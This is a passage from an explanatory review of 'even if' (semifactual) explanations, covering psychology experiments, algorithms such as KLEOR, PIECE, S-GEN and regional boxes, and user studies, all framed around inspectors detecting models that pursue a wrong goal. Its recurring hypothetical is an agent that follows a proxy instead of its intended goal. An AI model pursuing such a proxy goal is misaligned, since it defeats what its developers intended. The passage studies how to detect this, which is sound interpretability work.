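In the experiments described so far, the story or the experimenter supplied the alternative. In their second experiment, McCloy and Byrne studied which alternatives people choose for themselves, which is closer to the position of a tester who has to decide what to vary. Their 117 students read about Philip, who orders a Knickerbocker Glory sundae and comes out in a rash. The menu also offered a banana split and a chocolate sundae. Depending on the version, Philip was allergic to an ingredient in all three sundaes, in only the one he ate, or in that one and one other. Each student completed an "if only" thought for one menu and an "even if" thought for another, which listed restaurant dinners.

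When one of the rejected dishes would have prevented the reaction and the other would not, people tended to pick a different dish for each phrase. In their "if only" thoughts, 58% picked the dish that would have prevented the reaction and 8% picked the other. In their "even if" thoughts, 15% picked the dish that would have prevented it and 54% picked the other.

The version in which every dish contained the culprit is more informative about fault-finding. The most common "even if" thought (51%) mentioned no particular dish: "even if I'd chosen something else this would have happened". Most "if only" thoughts (64%) concerned the facts of the case, for example "if only I wasn't allergic to vanilla ice-cream". The "even if" thought is correct but leaves out vanilla, just as "wherever the coin is, the agent runs to the end" leaves out the agent's goal. However, students learned what the culprit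 was from Philip's story, while a tester usually has to find it.

The results were less clear when only the chosen dish contained the culprit. It should have been easy to complete an "if only" thought with another dish, but 37% of these thoughts still concerned the facts of the case, about as many as the 40% that named one of the two alternatives. McCloy and Byrne attributed this to the open-ended task. People do not always think of the most informative change, even when it is available, so a tester who relies on whatever comes to mind may miss it.

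### What readers infer from an "even if" sentence

In other experiments, Santamaría, Espino and Byrne (2005) measured what people take from a sentence by timing how quickly they read the next one. According to *Even if after If then conditionals* (Ruiz-Ballesteros and Moreno-Ríos, 2013), people read "not A and B" faster after "even if A, B" than after an ordinary "if A then B", but read "A and B" equally fast after both. For instance, "even if there had been apples, there would have been oranges" should make "there were no apples and there were oranges" quicker to read. The mental-model account predicts this pattern, since "not A and B" is the fact implied by "even if A, B".

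One result did not fit the mental-model account. On that account, "if only" sentences bring to mind the possibility "not A and not B", while "even if" sentences do not. People should therefore have read that possibility faster after "if only" than after "even if", but they did not. The two phrases may differ less in what they first bring to mind than the account suggests.

The clearest differences appear when people have to draw conclusions. Moreno-Ríos, García-Madruga and Byrne (2008), in *Inferences from semifactual ‘even if’ conditionals*, used sentences such as "even if he had worn his seatbelt he would have been injured". They then gave people one more fact:

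- From "he did not wear his seatbelt", people concluded that he was injured. With an ordinary "if", the standard conclusion is the opposite one, that he was not. Vidal points out that this is a fallacy, which people commit because they read "if" as "if and only if".
- From "he was injured", people concluded that nothing follows about the seatbelt. With an ordinary "if", the standard conclusion is that he wore it.

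The pattern held in three experiments, which compared "even if" with ordinary "if" and with "even though", and replaced it with "if … still" and "if … also". The inference from the injury bears most directly on wrong goals. A developer who watches an agent run to the end of a level, where the coin is, may take the run as evidence that the agent's goal is the coin. A developer who understands that "even if the coin had been elsewhere, the agent would have run to the end" should no longer treat the run as evidence of that goal.

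Reading several such sentences together is harder. Ruiz-Ballesteros and Moreno-Ríos gave 51 students pairs like "If there was a biologist then there was a lawyer" and "Even if there had not been a lawyer there would have been an engineer", and told them that there was a biologist. To conclude that there was an engineer, students had to think of a case that the second sentence only implies, in which both a lawyer and an engineer are present. 59% drew the conclusion, compared with 68% when the second sentence mentioned the lawyer's presence directly. The share who answered that nothing follows was 22% both times, so having to supply the missing case did not stop them. But when students had to reason backwards from the engineer to the biologist, only 40% to 50% drew the corresponding conclusion. If an audit report lists many "even if" findings and leaves readers to combine them, many readers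 may miss what follows from them.

Denials of "even if" sentences confuse people still more. In another experiment, 83 students at the University of Granada read sentences such as "Antonio denied that even if Messi had played, Barcelona would have won" and judged which conclusions followed. On average, 58% accepted "even if Messi had played, Barcelona would not have won", and 52% accepted "even if Messi had not played, Barcelona would have won". When the conclusions were plain statements, 46% accepted that Messi did not play and Barcelona won, and 45% accepted that he did not play and Barcelona did not win. Only 22% accepted the correct answer according to the mental-model account, that he played and Barcelona did not win.

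Neither theory easily explains these answers. If people simply suppose the first half of a sentence and judge the second, they should not be drawn to statements in which the first half is false. Defenders of mental models have to add that people reject one of the two possibilities they have in mind and keep the other, and that people differ in which one they reject. If an agent follows the coin when testers move it, the testers should say so directly rather than write "it is not true that even if we moved the coin, the agent would run to the end", which is logically adequate but which readers will interpret differently.

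### Correcting the belief that a feature matters

Developers of an agent with a wrong goal start out falsely believing that the intended feature drives its behaviour. An "even if" sentence is well suited to correcting this belief because it denies a causal link that people expect. Most people assume that seatbelts prevent injuries, but readers of the sentence about the injured man learn that a seatbelt would not have prevented his. Ratings of how much the runner's choice caused the outcome also fell.

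The stories of Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues provide better evidence, since their questions had right answers. The outcomes in these stories were overdetermined, as with the child whom the alarm had already woken. Participants who ignored the alarm would wrongly say that he would have stayed asleep if his sister had been silent. Adults answered correctly 85% of the time with "if" and 92% with "even if". The difference was larger for children, who answered correctly 68% of the time with "if" and 85% with "even if".

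However, these gains overstate how much people understood. Anyone who knows what "even if" means can complete the sentence with the outcome that occurred, without thinking about the alarm clock. The phrase conveys the right answer, but a developer also needs to know why the outcome stayed the same, because the model may have relied on the proxy.

The benefit also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. If nobody thought a feature was relevant, an "even if" explanation about it has no expectation to cancel. Such explanations should therefore help developers more when they are confident that the model learned the intended goal than when they already suspect it did not.

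### Making an outcome seem inevitable

The same change in belief has the drawback of reducing regret. Psychologists have long suggested that people judge whether an outcome was avoidable partly by asking whether other events would also have led to it. If so, the outcome looks inevitable and people seem to have less to regret. In the runner experiment, regret fell from 5.73 to 4.08 when students read that the newer drug had the same side effects, and completing an "even if" thought made them feel slightly less bad about the result.

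Regret can be useful because it can prompt people to change their behaviour. Byrne gives the example of a student who fails an exam, thinks "if only I hadn't spent so much time socialising", and resolves to socialise less next semester. A student who thinks "I would have failed even if I had stayed at home" has no such reason to socialise less. If people respond the same way to explanations of a model's decisions, "even if" explanations could make them less inclined to ask what should change.

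Moral judgements show a similar effect. McCloy and Byrne describe a 1996 study by Branscombe and colleagues in which people rewrote an account of a crime. They blamed a person more when changing that person's actions changed the outcome than when it left the outcome the same. According to Byrne, when a harmful action happens to have no bad result but people can imagine how it could have ended badly, they blame the person as much as someone whose action did end badly. The evidence on self-blame is mixed. A 1994 study by Boninger and colleagues, which used the same story about a runner, found that self-blame depended on whether the other drug would have helped, but McCloy and Byrne found no such effect.

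Imagined circumstances can change people's judgements even when they learn nothing new. In another set of experiments Byrne describes, people rated immoral acts, such as a passenger's demand that a stewardess move a Muslim passenger to another seat, at about 5 to 10 out of 100 for acceptability. After imagining circumstances in which the act would be acceptable, they rated it at about 45 to 50, and 20 seconds was enough for a large shift. The experiments show how easily people can reason away an objection, though they didn't involve "even if" thoughts. Someone who sees an agent run past a coin might likewise imagine a good reason for it and stop investigating.

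None of these experiments measured whether people asked fewer questions after an "even if" sentence, so the risk that such explanations discourage scrutiny is inferred from findings about regret, blame and bad feeling. The risk is greater, for example, for a rejected loan applicant, who has a reason to give up after reading "even if your income doubled, the bank would still refuse", than for a developer who remembers what the agent was supposed to do and so has a reason to investigate. Testers could reduce the risk by stating the intended behaviour in the same sentence: "Even when the coin is behind it, the agent runs to the end, although it should fetch the coin."

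## How algorithms find changes that leave a decision the same

People who choose their own alternative often miss the informative one, as some of McCloy and Byrne's students did with the sundae menu. A program can try thousands of changes, but many will leave the decision the same, so it needs a rule for choosing which one to show. Artelt and colleagues describe two conflicting aims. The change should be as large as possible, but it should involve few features so that people can follow it.

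Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey gives a fuller list of requirements. Ideally, a semifactual changes a single feature. The feature must be able to change in reality, and the altered case must resemble real data. People should find the explanation convincing even though it surprises them, and those who accept it should revise their view of what causes the outcome. Aryal and Keane exclude proxies because the explanation should not mislead people. They doubted that any method then available met all these requirements.

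### Retrieving a past case

The oldest methods come from case-based reasoning and retrieve past cases rather than creating new ones. They look for a convincing case that had the same outcome as the *query*, the case that needs explaining. If a system recommends discharging a patient with a moderate temperature, a method that Doyle and colleagues proposed in 2004 might cite a patient with a much higher temperature who also went home. The method scored each difference between the two patients by how convincing it would be, then added up the weighted scores. Someone had to write the scores by hand for every feature and outcome, and in one user test the researchers had to redefine them halfway through.

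KLEOR, which Cummins and Bridge introduced in 2006, needs no such scores. It first finds the query's *nearest unlike neighbour*, the most similar past case with a different outcome, which serves as a counterfactual. It then looks for a semifactual close to that neighbour but still on the query's side of the decision boundary. The method has three variants. Let q be the query, n its nearest unlike neighbour, and x a past case with the same outcome as q.

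- *Sim-Miss* picks the x that is most similar to n.
- *Global-Sim* adds the condition Sim(q, x) > Sim(q, n), so x must be more similar to the query than n is.
- *Attr-Sim* compares the features one by one and favours an x that is closer to q than n is on as many features as possible.

The bank in the earlier example gives one point per $1,000 of income and one per ten points of credit score, and requires 100 points. The query is the applicant with 60 points, and N is the nearest unlike neighbour. The bank's records contain three other refused applicants. Distances are in points.

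| Applicant | Income | Credit score | Points | Distance to the query | Distance to N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $20,000 | 400 | 60 | 0 | 31.6 |
| N (approved) | $50,000 | 500 | 100 | 31.6 | 0 |
| A | $52,000 | 470 | 99 | 32.8 | 3.6 |
| B | $45,000 | 500 | 95 | 26.9 | 5.0 |
| C | $44,000 | 480 | 92 | 25.3 | 6.3 |

Sim-Miss picks A, who is closest to N. Global-Sim rejects A because A is further from the query than N is, and picks B. Attr-Sim picks C, the only one closer to the query than N on both income and credit score. All three differ from the query in both features, so none shows which feature led to the denial.

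The local-region method, which Nugent and colleagues proposed in 2009, uses no particular counterfactual. It fits a simple statistical model, a logistic regression LR, to the cases around the query. Among the neighbours C with the query's outcome, it then picks the one to which the simple model gives the lowest probability of that outcome:

SF(q) = argmin LR(x), for x in C

The result is the most borderline case in the neighbourhood, provided that the simple model imitates the real one well there.

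Aryal and Keane's own method, *Most Distant Neighbours*, considers only cases with the query's outcome. For each feature f, it separates them into cases with higher and lower values than the query and gives each case x a score:

sfs = same(q, x)/F + diff(q_f, x_f)/diff_max

The first term is the share of all F features on which x matches the query. The second is the difference between x and the query on feature f, divided by the largest such difference available. The case with the highest score on any feature becomes the explanation.

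With five features, a case that differs only in income, by 30% of the maximum, scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A case that differs in four features, with income differing by the maximum, scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the method chooses it. This preference for cases with more differences was a problem on three of the survey's seven datasets, where every case the method chose differed from the query in more than three features. For their 2024 comparison, Aryal and Keane divided the score by the number of features that differ. In this example, the scores become 1.1 and 0.3, so the method chooses the first case instead.

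Retrieval has a more basic limit for someone looking for a wrong goal, because it can only return past cases. In the example with the intended feature S and the proxy P, the inputs that would show which one the model follows lie between the query and its nearest unlike neighbour. KLEOR searches there, but there are no past cases to retrieve. Real proxies are rarely perfect, so a few cases usually have one feature without the other. If the model ignores S, Most Distant Neighbours is well suited to finding such a case, because a case that differs fully from the query in S and matches it in everything else gets nearly the highest possible score.

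If the outcomes of past cases are the dataset's labels rather than the model's own answers, the explanations describe the data. A model that learned the wrong rule will then get the same explanations as one that learned the right rule.

### Generating a new case

PIECE, which Kenny and Keane published in 2021, creates images that need not exist in any dataset. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of activations, numbers that record how strongly the network's last layers respond to various patterns. For each activation, PIECE estimates how likely its value would be in pictures of the other class, based on the probability that the activation is above zero and the distribution of its strength when it is. An activation is "exceptional" if its value would be improbable in the other class. PIECE changes these activations one at a time to the values expected in that class, and stops just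 before the classifier's answer would change. A generative network then searches for a picture that produces the altered activations.

Later researchers adapted PIECE to tables of data. The version that Aryal and Keane describe in 2026 starts with the least probable feature and works through the rest. Its usefulness for finding wrong goals depends on this order. Suppose the model follows P, and the query has both S and P. If the method changes S first, the answer stays yes, and the resulting semifactual shows that the model doesn't need S. If it changes P first, the answer changes, and the method stops without producing a semifactual. With images, the activations have no names, so a person also has to work out from the picture what changed.

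Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, had a different purpose. They thought semifactuals were most useful to people who had received good news and might want something better still, such as a successful borrower who would like to make a smaller down payment. Their method, S-GEN, proposes m actions a₁ to a_m for a person x, and combines four quantities:

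- *Gain*, G, is how much the person benefits from the change. If a causal model of the features is available, the gain includes knock-on effects, such as a change in the debt-to-income ratio when someone earns less.
- *Plausibility*, P, is how well the resulting case fits the data.
- *Robustness*, H, is the lowest score that the model gives to any case close to the new one, minus the threshold for a positive decision. If H is above zero, small later changes will not undo the decision. A person who triples a home loan may need six months to find a house and might acquire another credit card in the meantime.
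- *Diversity*, R, is the average distance between the m proposals, so that they don't all suggest the same thing.

The method looks for the actions that maximise

(1/m) Σ P(x, aᵢ) · G(x, aᵢ) + γR, subject to H(x, aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every i,

where γ sets the weight of diversity. Because plausibility multiplies gain, an implausible proposal scores poorly however attractive it is.

Someone has to define gain by hand for each person, since borrowers want different things, such as shorter working hours or a larger house. In the version without a causal model, gain is the distance between the old case and the new one. Kenny and Huang's causal version passed their robustness test 87% of the time, compared with 54% and 7% for two counterfactual methods they had modified to stop short of the boundary. Robustness is also useful to an inspector, because if the answer stays the same across a whole neighbourhood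 of inputs when the intended feature is removed, it is unlikely to be a fluke of one input.

### Informative semifactuals and the seesaw

All these methods show that a decision stays the same, but not why. *Informative semifactuals*, which Aryal and Keane introduced in 2026, add the reason. In their example, a bank has approved Mark, whose credit score is 550, for a $20,000 loan, and he wonders whether he could have borrowed more. The basic semifactual is that the bank would have approved him even if he had asked for $65,000. The informative one adds that this is because his credit score is fair. The bank would have rejected him at $70,000, as it rejected Mary, who asked for that amount with a score of 300.

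The method treats each feature in turn as the key feature k and searches for an altered case x with two objectives:

- make |x_k − q_k|, the change in the key feature, as large as possible
- make Σ |x_i − q_i|, the total change in all the other features, as small as possible.

It also imposes two constraints. The model must give x the same answer it gives the query, and x must be about as probable as ordinary data. In the experiments, the logarithm of x's estimated probability density had to lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the average for the dataset. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 candidates, then recombines and mutates them for 100 generations to produce a set of good compromises between the two objectives.

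The method then draws a straight path from the query to each candidate:

x(t) = (1 − t) · q + t · x, with t running from 0 to 1

Halfway to Mark's semifactual, at t = 0.5, the loan is $42,500 and the credit score is still 550. At ten points along the path, the program calculates how much each feature contributes to keeping the answer the same. As the loan grows, its contribution falls and the credit score's contribution rises. The score hasn't changed, but a fair score matters more for a large loan than for a small one. Aryal and Keane call this pattern a *seesaw*. The method selects the candidate whose key feature shows the strongest downward trend, and names the feature with the strongest upward trend as the hidden feature.

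They also checked semifactuals from eight earlier methods for the seesaw pattern. Of the 10,300 semifactuals that had scored best on the usual measures, 9,175 (89%) showed it. Their own method, which is designed to search for the pattern, produced it almost every time on four of five datasets.

### Could the hidden feature be the proxy?

For an inspector, the added reason is the most promising part of any of these methods. In one sample explanation, the bank refuses Cora, who is 57, a loan of $14,318. It would still have refused if she had asked for only $1,397, "because your Age is 57". The semifactual alone would suggest that the amount hardly matters. If the bank never meant age to count, an inspector can spot the error from the added reason.

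The name of the hidden feature is less certain than the unchanged decision, however, because the program checks the decision by running the model but infers the feature from SHAP values. SHAP is a popular technique that divides a model's output among its input features. It calculates how much the expected output changes as each feature's value is revealed, one at a time, and averages those changes over every possible order.

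An invented loan model shows how a SHAP value is calculated. Applicants ask for either $20,000 or $65,000 and have a credit score of either 300 or 550, with all four combinations equally common. The model rejects only the large loan with the low score, so it approves 75% of applications. For an applicant with a score of 550 who asks for $65,000, taking the score into account before the amount raises the expected approval rate from 0.75 to 1, while taking it into account after the amount raises the rate from 0.5 to 1. The SHAP value of the credit score is the average of these two increases, 0.375.

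| | Loan of $20,000 | Loan of $65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount: full SHAP value | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Credit score: full SHAP value | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Loan amount: main effect only | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Credit score: main effect only | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The full SHAP values show the seesaw, but Aryal and Keane's program uses only main effects, which leave out the part of a contribution that comes from two features acting together. The main effect of a score of 550 is the approval rate among everyone with that score minus the overall rate. This difference does not depend on the applicant's loan amount, so it cannot rise as the loan grows. In a model with only these two features, the method would not find the seesaw in its own loan example. With more features, combinations of three or more affect the main effects that SHAP calculates, and the hidden feature itself may change a little along the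 path. The program can therefore find rising trends in real datasets, but they need not reflect the kind of support that "because" suggests.

The way the program measures a trend adds to the doubt, because the explanation may name the feature whose contribution rises most steadily rather than the most important feature. The formal definition of a trend, T = ∫ φ′(t) dt for a contribution φ, is the contribution at the end of the path minus the contribution at the start. The program instead uses Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently a series rises and ignores by how much. A contribution that rises from 0.010 to 0.011 without a dip gets the top score of 1, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 with a single dip scores lower.

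The 89% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Full SHAP values always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so if the key feature's contribution falls and the output doesn't, the other contributions must rise in total. Main effects don't have to add up this way, but the datasets have up to 23 features, and it would be surprising if none of the 22 other features showed an upward trend. Aryal and Keane did not test how often the pattern appears in poor semifactuals, which would have shown whether it indicates quality.

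The probability constraint may also hide the proxy. Inputs with P but without S were absent or rare in training, so the method may discard them before it calculates any contributions.

One more run of the model would settle much of this. In Cora's case, the inspector could leave the loan at $1,397 and change her age to 35. If the model approves the loan, her age was keeping the refusal in place, and the inspector has a counterfactual to prove it. If it still refuses, age was not the only obstacle. A named hidden feature is a useful lead when the inspector can check it this way, even if it came from a doubtful calculation. Without the check, the "because" is much less well supported than in Darwiche and Hirth's method, which proves its reasons. People may not notice the difference, and those in Aryal and Keane's own small study preferred the explanations that gave a reason.

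### Generating alterfactuals

Mertes and colleagues built their generator of alterfactual images out of two competing neural networks. One takes a picture and some random noise and produces an altered picture. It learns by minimising the sum of four losses:

- *Realism.* The second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones of the same class, and the generator is penalised when it gets caught.
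- *Classification.* The generator pays a penalty if the classifier's output for the new picture differs from its output for the original.
- *Similarity.* A standard index rates how alike two pictures look to people, and the generator tries to make it as low as possible.
- *Relevance.* The distance to a neural network's decision boundary is hard to calculate, so a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, imitates the network's decisions on the basis of its second-to-last layer. The penalty is the difference between the two pictures' distances to the simpler classifier's boundary.

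To produce counterfactuals, the same system aims for the opposite class and for high similarity, and drops the relevance loss.

Mertes and colleagues generated alterfactuals and counterfactuals for a network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The classifier gave 96.2% of the alterfactuals the same class as the original, and 87.7% of the counterfactuals the opposite class. The alterfactuals changed features such as the colour of the shoe or the width of the boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft. Keeping the class is the easier task, since a generator that returned every picture untouched would score 100%, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that alterfactuals are more reliable. This generator did change the pictures, as the similarity index averaged 0.32 for alterfactuals, compared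 with 0.90 for counterfactuals.

Results on other pictures were mixed. Without the relevance loss, the share of alterfactuals that kept their class was 95.9% for handwritten threes and eights, 84.3% for colour photographs of people wearing face masks correctly or incorrectly, and 48.9% for greyscale versions of the same photographs. Mertes and colleagues observe that only the mask stays the same in the greyscale examples, and take this as a sign that everything else is irrelevant. But the classifier changed its answer on more than half of these pictures, so something else probably mattered too.

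They acknowledge that an unchanged distance to the boundary doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features changed. In the bank example, an applicant with an income of $20,000 and a credit score of 400 has 60 points, and so does one with $40,000 and 200. The second is far from the first, gets the same refusal and is equally far from the boundary, so the change meets the formal definition, even though it alters the only two features the bank uses. An inspector who assumed that every changed feature was irrelevant would conclude that the bank ignores both.

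The realism loss can also keep an inspector from discovering what the classifier has learned. Suppose the boots in the training pictures always had a shop's logo in the corner, and the classifier learned to rely on the logo. An alterfactual with the logo but no shaft would reveal this, because the classifier would still call it a boot. But the training pictures contain no boots without shafts, so the second network would flag the picture as a fake, and the generator would learn to avoid making it.

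### Boxes and anchors

Some methods describe a whole region in which the prediction stays the same, rather than one altered input. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses a box, which gives a range of permitted values for every feature. The box must contain the query. Its *precision*, the share of points inside it whose prediction is close enough to the query's, should be 1. Its *coverage*, the share of all points that fall inside it, should be as large as possible.

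One of their boxes is for a 22-year-old woman whom a model rates as a moderate credit risk. Some of the box's nine features show what a box can tell us that single changes can't.

| Feature | Customer | Range if only this feature changes | Range if all features may change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | Female, male | Female, male |
| Age | 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 22 |
| Housing | Rents | Any | Rents |
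| Credit amount | €4,000 | €2,127 to €8,424 | €4,000 to €5,389 |
| Duration in months | 30 | 6 to 44 | 26 to 33 |

A tester who varied one feature at a time would find that changing only age or only housing never changes the prediction. The box suggests that both matter in combination with other features. This is another case of overdetermination, which this method makes visible.

Dandl and colleagues prove two theorems that help show from such a table which features matter to the model. If a box cannot be extended in any direction without losing precision, the model uses every feature whose range in the box is narrower than its full range, such as age. If precision is exactly 1, a feature that spans its full range does not matter near the query, which would be a warning sign for a feature the model was intended to use. Dandl and colleagues note that a full range for gender does not prove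 that the model is fair.

The method first changes one feature of the query at a time and runs the model on each result, even if such inputs never occur in the data. This sets the outer limits of the box. Some versions then shrink the box from those limits, while others expand a smaller box toward them. For a model that follows the proxy P, the box around S = P = 1 allows both values of the intended feature S but only P = 1, which shows that the model ignores S in that region and relies on P. A model that follows "S or P" can produce the same box. A second box around S = P = 0 distinguishes the two models, because it leaves S free under "P" but fixes both features under "S or P".

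In practice the program only samples points, so it cannot guarantee that a box satisfies the theorems. In tests on six datasets, a final stage of corrections improved the boxes but took about 57,000 extra runs of the model per box. Even then, only 35% to 45% of the boxes were as large as they could be. The datasets had at most 18 features, and Dandl and colleagues left images and text to future work.

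*Anchors*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, are a simpler kind of box. The method looks for a few features whose present values keep the answer the same while all the other features vary. Each feature is either fixed completely or free, unless someone divides its values into bins beforehand. The program tests a candidate by shuffling the columns of the dataset independently. This breaks up correlations and creates combinations that never occurred, so for a model that follows P, the anchor is P.

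By default an anchor needs a precision of 95%, so up to one in twenty of the inputs that fit its rule may get a different decision. Dandl and colleagues required a precision of 1 when they compared anchors with their own boxes. The boxes had higher coverage and precision, and took fewer runs of the model before the corrections. Kenny and Huang object that sufficient features of this kind give no guidance on how to construct a meaningful semifactual. They are right when the user is a borrower who wants advice, but an inspector wants to know what the model relies on, and an anchor shows this directly.

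### Are counterfactuals the best guides?

KLEOR and PIECE use a counterfactual to guide the search for a semifactual, while Most Distant Neighbours and S-GEN do not. To find out which approach works better, Aryal and Keane compared four methods of each kind in 2024 on seven tabular datasets, mostly about credit, income and health. They used five measures:

- *distance* from the query, where further is better
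- *plausibility*, the distance to the nearest training case, where closer is better
- *confusability*, which is high if the semifactual looks like a member of the other class
- *robustness*, which is high if small changes to the query leave the explanation much the same
- *sparsity*, which is highest if only one feature changes.

The answer was no, because methods of both kinds alternated in the overall ranking. No method did well on everything. The best three were Most Distant Neighbours, the local-region method and C2C-VAE, which blends the query with a guiding counterfactual in a compressed representation. The table shows their ranks among the eight methods.

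| Method | Distance | Plausibility | Confusability | Robustness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Distant Neighbours | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C2C-VAE | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Local-region method | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Methods that retrieve real cases produced more plausible semifactuals than those that generate new ones. As a group, the guided methods were more robust.

Methods tend to do best in tests run by their own inventors. Most Distant Neighbours came first in 2024 and did best in the 2023 survey, both times in tests by its inventors, and one of the survey's six measures was the method's own scoring formula. S-GEN beat every rival in Kenny and Huang's experiments, but it was not among the best three in 2024. In 2026, Aryal and Keane's informative semifactuals generally beat the best results of the earlier methods. Researchers naturally measure what they designed a method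 to achieve, so this pattern doesn't suggest bad faith, but it makes the rankings a weak guide for anyone with a different purpose.

### Convincing a customer and informing an inspector

None of these measures tests whether an explanation reveals a wrong goal, and some penalize explanations that do. Suppose again that a model follows P and that the training data contain only cases with both features or neither. The semifactual that removes S and keeps P has perfect sparsity. But it is the least plausible input possible, because every training case is at least one feature away, and it is highly confusable, because it lies halfway between the two classes. A semifactual that keeps both S and P and changes some third feature would score better on plausibility and confusability, though it would be useless for detecting the wrong goal. A benchmark for inspectors would instead use models whose rules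 the experimenters already know, and count how often a method returns an input that distinguishes the model's rule from the intended one.

The measures are reasonable given the survey's requirements, which mostly concern the person affected by the decision. A bank shouldn't tell customers about impossible applicants, and customers are more likely to accept a refusal if even a large change to their application wouldn't have reversed it. But according to the survey, semifactuals also dissuade people from questioning outcomes. Inspectors have to question outcomes, so they need diagnostic explanations, in which the model gives an answer that would be unlikely if it had learned the intended goal. The size of a change, or how surprising it is, has little to do with whether an explanation is diagnostic.

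The patient with the high temperature shows how much the two purposes differ. A doctor wondering whether a patient with a moderate temperature can go home would be reassured that someone with a much higher temperature also went home. But the same case gives an inspector who knows that the system was supposed to keep feverish patients in hospital a reason to suspect that it ignores temperature.

Most of the methods give the inspector no way to specify the intended feature. They treat all features alike, or rank them by how much they change or how improbable they are, so they focus on the intended feature only by chance. S-GEN would be the easiest to adapt, because its users already define gain by hand. An inspector could define gain as the amount of the intended feature that a change removes, and give plausibility less weight. The search would then look for the input that loses as much of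 the intended feature as possible while the model's decision stays the same.

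## Experiments on whether people understand a model better

Few researchers have tested whether invariance explanations help people understand a model. A program can score explanations for distance or plausibility without showing them to anyone, but those scores don't measure understanding. Two experiments compare alterfactuals directly with counterfactuals, and alterfactuals did better in both, but on different tests.

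### Forged documents and misclassified shoes

In 2022, Mertes and colleagues told 113 online workers that an AI had learned to detect forged historical documents. This was the imaginary AI described earlier, which always uses the word count, sometimes uses the colour of the parchment and never uses the year of creation. One group saw alterfactuals, one saw counterfactuals, one saw both and one saw neither. For the 40-word sample document, the counterfactual raised the word count to 51, and the alterfactual changed the date and the parchment colour. Participants predicted the AI's verdict on eight documents, earning 50 cents for each correct answer, and then rated how much they agreed that each feature was relevant.

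The people who saw alterfactuals knew better than any other group which features mattered, but they were not reliably better at predicting the verdicts.

In 2024, Mertes and colleagues repeated the comparison with 131 students and a real classifier, the one that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The students predicted the classifier's answer for eight pictures, half of which it had got wrong, and learned the right answer after each one. They then rated the relevance of four features. Two affected the classifier's answers (whether the shoe had a shaft and whether it had a raised heel) and two did not (the width of the shaft and the colour or pattern of the surface). This time alterfactuals improved the predictions, but the groups did not differ reliably in how well they knew which features mattered.

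The table gives the advantage of alterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Alterfactuals compared with | Knowing which features matter (2022) | Predicting decisions (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| No explanation | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Both kinds together | 1.24 | −0.18 (not reliable) |

Mertes and colleagues suggest that the students already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, so explanations could add little. Even students who saw no explanations did very well at identifying the relevant features. A difference in the questions could also account for the change in results. In 2022, the only reliable gain was on parchment colour, the feature that mattered only sometimes. The groups did not differ reliably on the word count, which always mattered, or on the year, which never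 did. The shoe experiment did not ask about any feature that mattered only sometimes, so it could not test whether alterfactuals would produce the same gain again.

Alterfactuals are designed to show which features are irrelevant, but they taught people that one was relevant, possibly because they also show what has to stay fixed. An alterfactual can change the parchment of a 40-word document from dark to light, but it can't do this for a dark document of 100 words, because the verdict would change. A reader who compares the two can work out that colour matters in some cases. Counterfactuals seem to have had the opposite effect. The reported effect sizes imply that people who saw them understood the role of colour about 0.6 standard deviations worse than people who saw no explanation. An explanation that mentions only the word count may lead readers to think that nothing else matters.

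This is encouraging for anyone inspecting a model that uses a proxy only in some cases, because such a model is hard to catch. But the agent that runs past the coin ignores the intended feature completely. To notice this, a reader must learn that a feature never matters. Neither experiment found that alterfactuals reliably help with that, even though Mertes and colleagues designed them to show it.

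### How solid is the result about forgeries?

Participants in the 2022 experiment had to press a button to see each explanation. Mertes and colleagues moved anyone who never pressed it into the group without explanations. This undoes the random assignment, because people who look at explanations are probably more attentive and might have understood the AI better anyway.

It also affected many people. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, which depend on the number of participants, imply that only 45 people remained in the three explanation groups. The other reported statistics suggest that about 15 people saw alterfactuals, 19 counterfactuals, 11 both and 68 neither. If the four groups were originally about equal, roughly 40 of the 85 people who should have seen explanations never opened one.

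However, attentiveness alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of alterfactuals. If it did, people who opened counterfactuals should also have done better than the group without explanations, and they did not. The comparison between the two types of explanation is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison with no explanation, but it is based on about 34 people. Reanalyzing the data with everyone in their original group would show how much moving people between groups affected the results.

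The evidence that people did worse when they saw both kinds of explanation is weaker still. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the amount of information overwhelmed people. The group that saw both kinds scored reliably lower than the group that saw only alterfactuals, but it scored only about 0.4 standard deviations below the group without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance with 11 people. In 2024, the students who saw both kinds predicted slightly better than those who saw only alterfactuals, so there was no sign of overload.

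Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For prediction accuracy, the 2022 paper reports F = 2.63 and p = .217. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and it should be about .054 for that F. If the F is right, the groups came close to a reliable difference in prediction accuracy, and the contrast between the two experiments is smaller than it looks. For the word count, the paper reports F = 0.03 and p = .099, but that F implies a p-value of about .99. This second error does not change the conclusion.

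Mertes and colleagues also do not say which rating they counted as correct for parchment colour, although the main result depends on this choice. Colour matters in some cases and not in others, so someone who "somewhat agreed" that it was relevant may have understood the AI better than someone who strongly agreed.

### Did the explanations give away the answer?

The 2024 result has a different problem. The students could see the explanations while they predicted the classifier's answer, and an alterfactual nearly reveals that answer.

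Suppose the classifier has mistaken a sneaker for a boot. The student sees the sneaker and has to guess the classifier's label. The student can move a slider to replace the picture with its alterfactual, which, according to the instructions, the classifier would label the same way. The program that generates alterfactuals also learned to make them look like real members of the class the classifier had chosen. If the alterfactual looks like a boot, the student can answer "boot" without knowing why the classifier made the mistake.

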